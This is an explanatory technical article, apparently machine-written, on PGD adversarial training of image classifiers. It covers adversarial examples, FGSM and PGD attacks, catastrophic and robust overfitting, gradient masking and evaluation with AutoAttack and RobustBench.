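# PGD adversarial training and how it changes a network's sensitivity to input directions

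## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to an input direction?

PGD adversarial training makes neural networks less prone to errors caused by small changes to their input. At each training step, projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the examples within a small fixed limit to raise the network's error as much as it can, and the network then learns from the altered examples. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The training makes classifiers more resistant to such changes, but usually less accurate on ordinary images. It also affects how strongly the output responds to pixel changes and which patterns of change it responds to most.

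### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and its output f(x) is a list of scores, or logits, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries and f(x) has ten.

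For training, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a loss L measures how badly the network did on an image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on unaltered training images.

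An image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to it is a vector δ with a length and a direction. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across the pixels, such as brightening the left half and darkening the right half by the same amount.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and still leave the message readable. A survey of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the field to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. According to the survey, two teams independently worked out in 2013 how to build such inputs with gradients. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and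 colleagues (2013), found the effect in deep image networks and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their results show that the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average distortion of only about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as large, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified.

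### Budgets and the two accuracies

Anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole image, so a claim of robustness must specify a limit on the attacker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD training standard, defines a set of allowed perturbations for each image. This set is nearly always a ball containing every perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Most of the literature uses the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can change every entry at once, each by up to ε.

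The most common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The denominator comes from how computers store images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to eight levels, so a mid-grey of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs.

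Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. If all 3,072 entries move by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) gives the general rule that an ℓ2 budget has to grow with the square root of the number of inputs to keep the change per pixel at the same order of magnitude.

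Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, in the strict definition of the benchmark *RobustBench* (2020), is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within a fixed budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still gets right. If a network gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack flips 40 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its measured robust accuracy is 50%, but a better attack might flip 45. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it means little unless the attack and budget are reported with it. Methods that prove robustness mathematically give a lower bound, which is often far too low.

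### The gradient rule and the one-step attack

How should an attacker spend the budget? The input gradient g gives a first answer. It is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input entry, with the weights held fixed, and the same backward pass that networks use in training computes it cheaply. For a small change δ, the loss changes by approximately the dot product

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

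where d is the number of inputs. Take an ℓ∞ budget first. Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the entries do not compete with one another. The most that entry i can add is ε|gᵢ|, which it adds when δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ. Summing over the entries gives

largest increase ≈ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ∞ attacker's power depends on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the entries of δ share one total length, so making one larger leaves less for the others. The dot product is then largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and the increase is ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state a lemma that covers both cases. To first order, the strongest attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the input gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp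 norm.

The ℓ∞ derivation also hands the attacker a recipe:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives it the same way, by treating the loss as linear around the image. It requires one gradient computation and one step. With ε = 0.1, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87%. On handwritten digits, which people can still read after much larger changes, ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 89% for one network and 99.9% for a simple linear classifier. PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind.

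FGSM is powerful because it adds up many small changes to the loss. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 gradient entries, all of magnitude 0.01 but with mixed signs, and the budget is 8/255, then changing a single input value can change the loss by only 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. FGSM sets the sign of each change so that all 3,072 contributions are positive, and together they raise the loss by about 0.96. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 before the attack, that increase lowers it to about 0.34.

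If we instead choose the sign of each entry's change by coin flip, the perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as before, but about half of the contributions to the loss are negative and nearly cancel the positive ones. The sum of 3,072 random signs is typically about √3,072 ≈ 55 in size rather than 3,072, so the loss rises or falls with equal probability by about 0.02, and the probability of 0.9 shifts by less than two percentage points. This effect is about 55 times smaller than before, although the two perturbations differ only in direction.

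That factor is √d, so it grows with the size of the image. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) also proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the predicted label. For their ImageNet networks √d is about 400, which is why random noise that fools such a network is plainly visible and an adversarial perturbation is not.

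They also studied an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space, which is only ten times as long when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. In tests on four networks, with 1,000 images for each, the measured lengths were on average within about 10% of this formula for subspaces down to that size. A single sensitive direction is enough to produce this result, because projecting any fixed vector onto a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions preserves, on average, about a tenth of its length. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks had many sensitive directions.

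Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that with weights of a fixed average size, the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, and so with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this account by pointing out that networks are usually initialised with weights scaled by 1/√d, so each weight is smaller when there are more inputs. They proved that for most common architectures, the damage at the start of training therefore grows like √d.

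This analysis treats the loss as linear, and opinions differ on how well that holds across a whole perturbation budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their first-order predictions closely matched measured damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which splits a network exactly into the linear pieces along a line, found that images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. These findings can both be true, because a line may cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ. However, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the initial gradient, where the linear rule predicts a lower loss. The rule is therefore best treated as an estimate, and FGSM as a fast attack that can be beaten by one that takes more steps.

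### From the loss to the scores: the Jacobian

The input gradient concerns a single number, the loss. To describe how the whole list of scores responds, one needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input. For CIFAR-10 it has ten rows and 3,072 columns, and for a small change

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For networks built from them, the formula is exact until a unit switches on or off (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*).

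The network's sensitivity to a direction v at the image x is the length ‖Jv‖₂, where v is a vector of length one. If the sensitivity is 2, moving the image by 0.1 along v moves the scores by about 0.2.

The network is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, and the singular values of J measure this. The first singular value, σ₁, is the greatest sensitivity to any unit direction. The second, σ₂, is the greatest sensitivity among unit directions perpendicular to that one, and so on. Because J has ten rows, at most ten of its singular values are above zero. At any one image, then, at least 3,062 of the 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions leave the scores unchanged to first order. These directions vary from image to image because J does. An internal layer has many more outputs, so its Jacobian can have many more sensitive directions.

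Two summaries of the singular values recur in the literature. The spectral norm is the largest one, σ₁, and gives the worst case: no direction moves the scores faster. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, and it gives the average case. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show why. Add independent random noise of variance s² to every input, and the expected squared movement of the output is s² times the squared Frobenius norm. (They apply this to the class probabilities, but the algebra is the same for the scores.)

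Two networks can have the same Frobenius norm but different spectral norms. Suppose one network has a first singular value of 6 and nine others of 1, and a second has ten singular values of about 2.1. Both have a Frobenius norm of about 6.7, so random noise disturbs their scores equally, but the first network is nearly three times as sensitive in its worst direction as the second is in its own. The second network is still about 17 times as sensitive in its worst direction as in a typical random one, because it has only ten nonzero singular values among 3,072 input dimensions. This is the smallest ratio possible for a classifier with ten scores and 3,072 inputs, unless its scores do not respond to the input at all.

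By the chain rule, the input gradient is g = Jᵀr, where Jᵀ is the Jacobian J with its rows and columns exchanged and r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy, r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, r shrinks towards zero, and so does g. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.999 can cut the input gradient a hundredfold even if J stays the same. A small input gradient may therefore mean that the network's scores barely respond to the pixels, or that the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1 for that image.

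## How does PGD adversarial training work?

PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow the loss even where the linear estimate from FGSM's single gradient is inaccurate.

### The objective

In place of the ordinary training loss at each image, Mądry and colleagues used the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

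Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over images x with labels y. In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss on one image while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the trainer searches for weights that keep this loss low on average.

If the worst-case cross-entropy in this objective is below ln 2 (about 0.69) for an image, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change its prediction.

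Above that level, a higher loss need not mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each, so the prediction is still right and the loss is 0.92. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first perturbation, even though it leaves the prediction correct. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that using such a loss in place of the error itself voids the robustness guarantees of the trained classifier. Their version, in which the attacker and the trainer optimise different quantities, reached about the same robustness as the usual method.

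### The algorithm

In pseudocode, with K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, training under an ℓ∞ budget looks like this:

```
for each epoch (one pass through the training set):
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            δ ← clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
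        θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The attack starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the image. Each image gets a new starting point in every epoch, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack several times per batch.

Next comes the FGSM rule with the smaller step α, and after it the clipping line, which is the projection. It replaces a perturbation that has left the allowed set with the nearest one inside it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer. Implementations usually also keep x + δ within the valid range of pixel values. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is an odd name for it. It comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.)

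After K rounds, the trainer makes one ordinary weight update on the altered batch. The unaltered images play no direct part in it.

As an example, suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The input is (0.50, 0.55), the correct class is 1, the budget is ε = 0.1 and the step size is α = 0.06. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is (p − 1) × (3, −2). Since p is below 1, the gradient's signs are always (−, +), so each step lowers x₁ by 0.06 and raises x₂ by 0.06.

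| | δ | x + δ | z | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.55) | 0.40 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
| Random start | (0.03, 0.02) | (0.53, 0.57) | 0.45 | 0.611 | 0.493 |
| After step 1 | (−0.03, 0.08) | (0.47, 0.63) | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.621 |
| After step 2 | (−0.09, 0.10) | (0.41, 0.65) | −0.07 | 0.483 | 0.729 |

The random start happens to make the input slightly easier to classify. The second step takes δ to (−0.09, 0.14), and the projection cuts the second entry back to 0.10, where the classifier gets the input wrong.

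The gradient with respect to the weights is (p − 1) × (x + δ), or about (−0.212, −0.336). With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the weights from (3, −2) to about (3.021, −1.966). This raises the probability of class 1 at the altered input from 0.483 to 0.490.

The most damaging perturbation here is (−0.1, 0.1), with a loss of 0.744. FGSM would have found it in one step, because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. Repeated steps are worth the extra computation on deep networks, where the signs can change between steps.

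### Why the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed

The algorithm treats δ as a constant when it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It doesn't differentiate through the K steps of the attack, even though slightly different weights would have led PGD to a slightly different δ.

The justification is Danskin's theorem, from 1967. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss at one image over all allowed perturbations. If a single perturbation δ* attains that maximum, and the loss has a continuous derivative in θ, then

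∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Since δ* is the attacker's best choice, no small shift within the allowed set raises the loss to first order. Any change in δ* caused by a tiny change in the weights therefore adds nothing to the derivative. In the two-input example, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so a tiny change in the weights doesn't move it.

Deep networks break these assumptions because the derivative jumps wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues argue that the set of such points has zero volume, so training should never land exactly on one. A version of the theorem also exists for non-smooth functions, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that it still needs a truly optimal δ, and that a wrong one can produce a zero gradient, which stops training.

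PGD finds local maxima of the loss, which may not be the global maximum that Danskin's theorem requires. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason. Mądry and colleagues suggest applying it to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss in that region, though perhaps not over the whole perturbation budget.

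A weight update can raise the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose the weight gradients at the two perturbations are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size t against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5t but raises it at the second by 3t. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against any nonzero gradient at a worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, with a counterexample that holds for every learning rate. Their corrected method gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. However, ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer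 that rescales activations, and they report that current theory cannot explain why.

The case for the update rule is therefore mostly empirical. In the original experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

### Does PGD find the worst perturbation?

Finding the exact maximum is generally intractable for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on where PGD starts. They took five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, whether the network had standard or PGD training.

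The PGD runs reached different maxima of the loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss has many separate maxima with nearly equal values, and an attacker loses little by settling for the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

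Restarts cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak, and the sample of images was tiny. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran a stricter check in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a small digit classifier with PGD and then tested it with an exact solver. At ε = 0.1, the classifier labeled 97.66% of the digits correctly under PGD, and the solver verified 96.7% as robust, so PGD missed successful perturbations for at most about 1% of the digits. The solver was too slow for the full budget of 0.3 or for larger networks.

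A single PGD run isn't enough to measure robustness, even though different runs reach similar peak losses. Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run but 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

### The original results and the role of network size

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of size 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. Seven steps can move a pixel value by up to 14, and the allowed range is 16 wide (8 on either side of the original value), so PGD can cross nearly the whole range from any starting point.

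The MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.2% for the same design after standard training. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3%, whereas FGSM alone reduced the standard network's accuracy to 6.4%. CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table gives accuracies for two residual networks, a common type of image classifier. One has layers ten times as wide as the other's.

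| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy and only 2.1 points of accuracy under attack. With standard training, it added 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

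Network size had a more pronounced effect on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two and four filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that learned the digits well under standard training predicted the same class for every image under PGD training. A constant prediction is correct for only about a tenth of the digits, but no perturbation can change it. Networks with more filters learned to classify the digits under PGD training, and their loss on PGD examples was lower.

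Adversarial training may require a larger network than standard training. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points and still cut through the small boxes of perturbed inputs that an ℓ∞ budget allows around them. To avoid every box, the boundary has to bend more, and a small network may be unable to represent it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust accuracy as much more sensitive to capacity and architecture than standard accuracy. One response is distillation, which uses a large robust network as the teacher for a smaller one.

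### What it costs

PGD training with K attack steps needs K + 1 backward passes per batch, one for each step and one for the weight update, while standard training needs only one. The seven-step recipe therefore needs eight. Wong and colleagues measured a training time of about 83 hours for the original CIFAR-10 code on one graphics card.

Wong and colleagues compared PGD training with two faster methods. "Free" adversarial training, proposed by Shafahi and colleagues in 2019, uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. FGSM training makes one attack step and one weight update, which takes two backward passes. In Wong and colleagues' timings, an epoch took 13 seconds with the free method, 25 with FGSM and 105 with seven-step PGD,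 almost exactly the 1:2:8 ratio of their backward passes per weight update.

Parts of the training setup other than the attack accounted for much of the original 83 hours. Wong and colleagues used a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With these changes, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes with PGD and six minutes with FGSM. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training and the free method both reached 43% robust accuracy, but FGSM took 12 hours and the free method took 52.

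"Fast is better than free" concludes that FGSM training from a random start is as effective as PGD training. But in the paper's longer CIFAR-10 runs, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while the best FGSM variant reached 46.1%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the wide network trained with FGSM scored 95.1% on FGSM examples, higher than on clean images, but 0.0% on PGD examples. Wong and colleagues found that networks trained this way often become somewhat robust, then lose all their robustness within an epoch or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

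*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) shows this break in an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had suddenly become more robust.

The collapse happens because the linear approximation behind FGSM fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine equals 1 if the loss is linear there. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image was almost unrelated to the gradient a short distance away. One big step along it then produces a harmless example, and the network in effect trains on easy images. This can happen even in a shallow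 network. In one with a single convolutional layer and four filters, one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues credited the random start with making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation onto a corner of the allowed box, where each entry is exactly ε or −ε. Robust accuracy stayed at about 50.6%, so variety was not essential. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When both runs stopped early, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start, which supports this explanation.

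A random start also does not reliably prevent collapse. It failed completely in experiments at ε = 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Even two-step PGD collapsed at large enough perturbation budgets.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting on a finer time scale. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy. Because the training loss is nearly flat along that line, gradient descent does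 little to move the weights back.

The simplest safeguard, used by Wong and colleagues, is to run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early leaves a weaker model, so most later work tries to prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into added randomness, extra penalty terms, adaptive step sizes and better starting points for the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, rewards gradients that point the same way across the budget. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs even at ε = 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

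Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Without the reset, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. None of the four runs with it did, though Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. When the threshold was ten points instead of eight, one of those runs reset an epoch too late and failed. The method also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

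With such protections, the faster methods nearly match multi-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, Pan's method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights. Training with Pan's method took about one hour instead of two.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step PGD training largely avoids this collapse at common budgets, but its robust accuracy on test images can decline more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment and found that this accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by epoch 200. They called this robust overfitting, because the loss on altered training images kept falling while robust test accuracy got worse. Clean test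 accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

Robust accuracy fell with further training on every dataset tested, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. On ImageNet at 4/255, further training of a released model lowered its robust accuracy from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%. This is unusual for deep learning, where test accuracy normally keeps improving or levels off as training continues.

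Testing the network with a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and can be detected only on images outside the training set. It can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues lowered the FGSM step size enough to prevent the sudden collapse and still saw the slow decline.

Their remedy was early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the weights that performed best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, close to the 53.3% achieved by the best weights from the whole run. Weight penalties and two ways of altering the training images, masking out patches and blending pairs of images, did no better than early stopping on their own. Wider networks were more robust, but their robustness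 declined just as clearly during training. Only adding 500,000 images, labelled by a standard classifier, improved substantially on early stopping, reaching 59.8% at the best point in training.

The finding also changed how PGD training compares with TRADES, a method that balances clean against robust error. With early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES on the same architecture under the same kind of attack. TRADES had seemed a clear advance over PGD training, but its published figure came from weights saved before the decline.

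The cause of the decline is still unsettled. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites studies that attribute it to sharp loss landscapes, in which small weight changes raise the loss steeply, and to the memorisation of training images that the network cannot classify robustly. It lists early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. In Pan's comparison, every method kept the weights that performed best on held-out images, and weight averaging still raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100.

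## How much robustness does it give, and how much clean accuracy does it cost?

A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and then attacked it at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 85.0% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 57.0% under FGSM, 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 47.5% under 100-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

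The choice of attack can also change which defense looks better. In the same tests, an add-on called CIFS, which suppresses internal channels that attacks exploit, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 51.3% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.7%.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the input gradient that PGD follows doesn't help find them. The network then appears robust even though another attack can still fool it.

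With cross-entropy loss, large gaps between class scores can easily stop PGD from working by accident. Suppose the correct class scores 5 higher than the only other plausible class, which then has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction on any input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the gap is now 500, and the other class's probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The input gradient becomes exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started.

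Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the input gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Another defence had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.0% under an attack that used a different loss.

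### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which doesn't need to be tuned for each new defence. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and check their progress at fixed iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the highest-loss input it has found.

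One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. If these are 6, 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, so the trick that blinds cross-entropy has no effect here. The loss rises to zero as the runner-up catches up with the correct class and becomes positive once the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and runs it for nine classes, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong answer.

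The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot stop it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

Combining different attacks matters because a defence can completely withstand some of them. One network in the study kept only the largest activations in each layer. FAB caused no additional errors, leaving the network's accuracy at 79.3%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.4% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. The published accuracy under attack was 52.4%.

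Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

PGD training held up much better under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, three points below the previously reported 47.04%. Several later defences reported as more robust than this network were actually less robust, and the strongest defences were all variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack can reduce measured robustness more for networks trained with faster methods. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a modified FGSM method had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under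 AutoAttack.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on true robustness. The literature survey in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### The leaderboard and the current scores

RobustBench publishes models' AutoAttack results at fixed perturbation budgets. Its entry rules exclude, among others, defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular model. A second column on the leaderboard gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced. Models are ranked by that column.

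On CIFAR-10, which model is best depends on which of the two columns is used. *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack column and ranks a model with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust. That model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an already trained robust network and blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average value. Changes within that range don't affect later layers, so the gradient there is zero. An adaptive attack that computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the blocking step lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the underlying network without the add-on.

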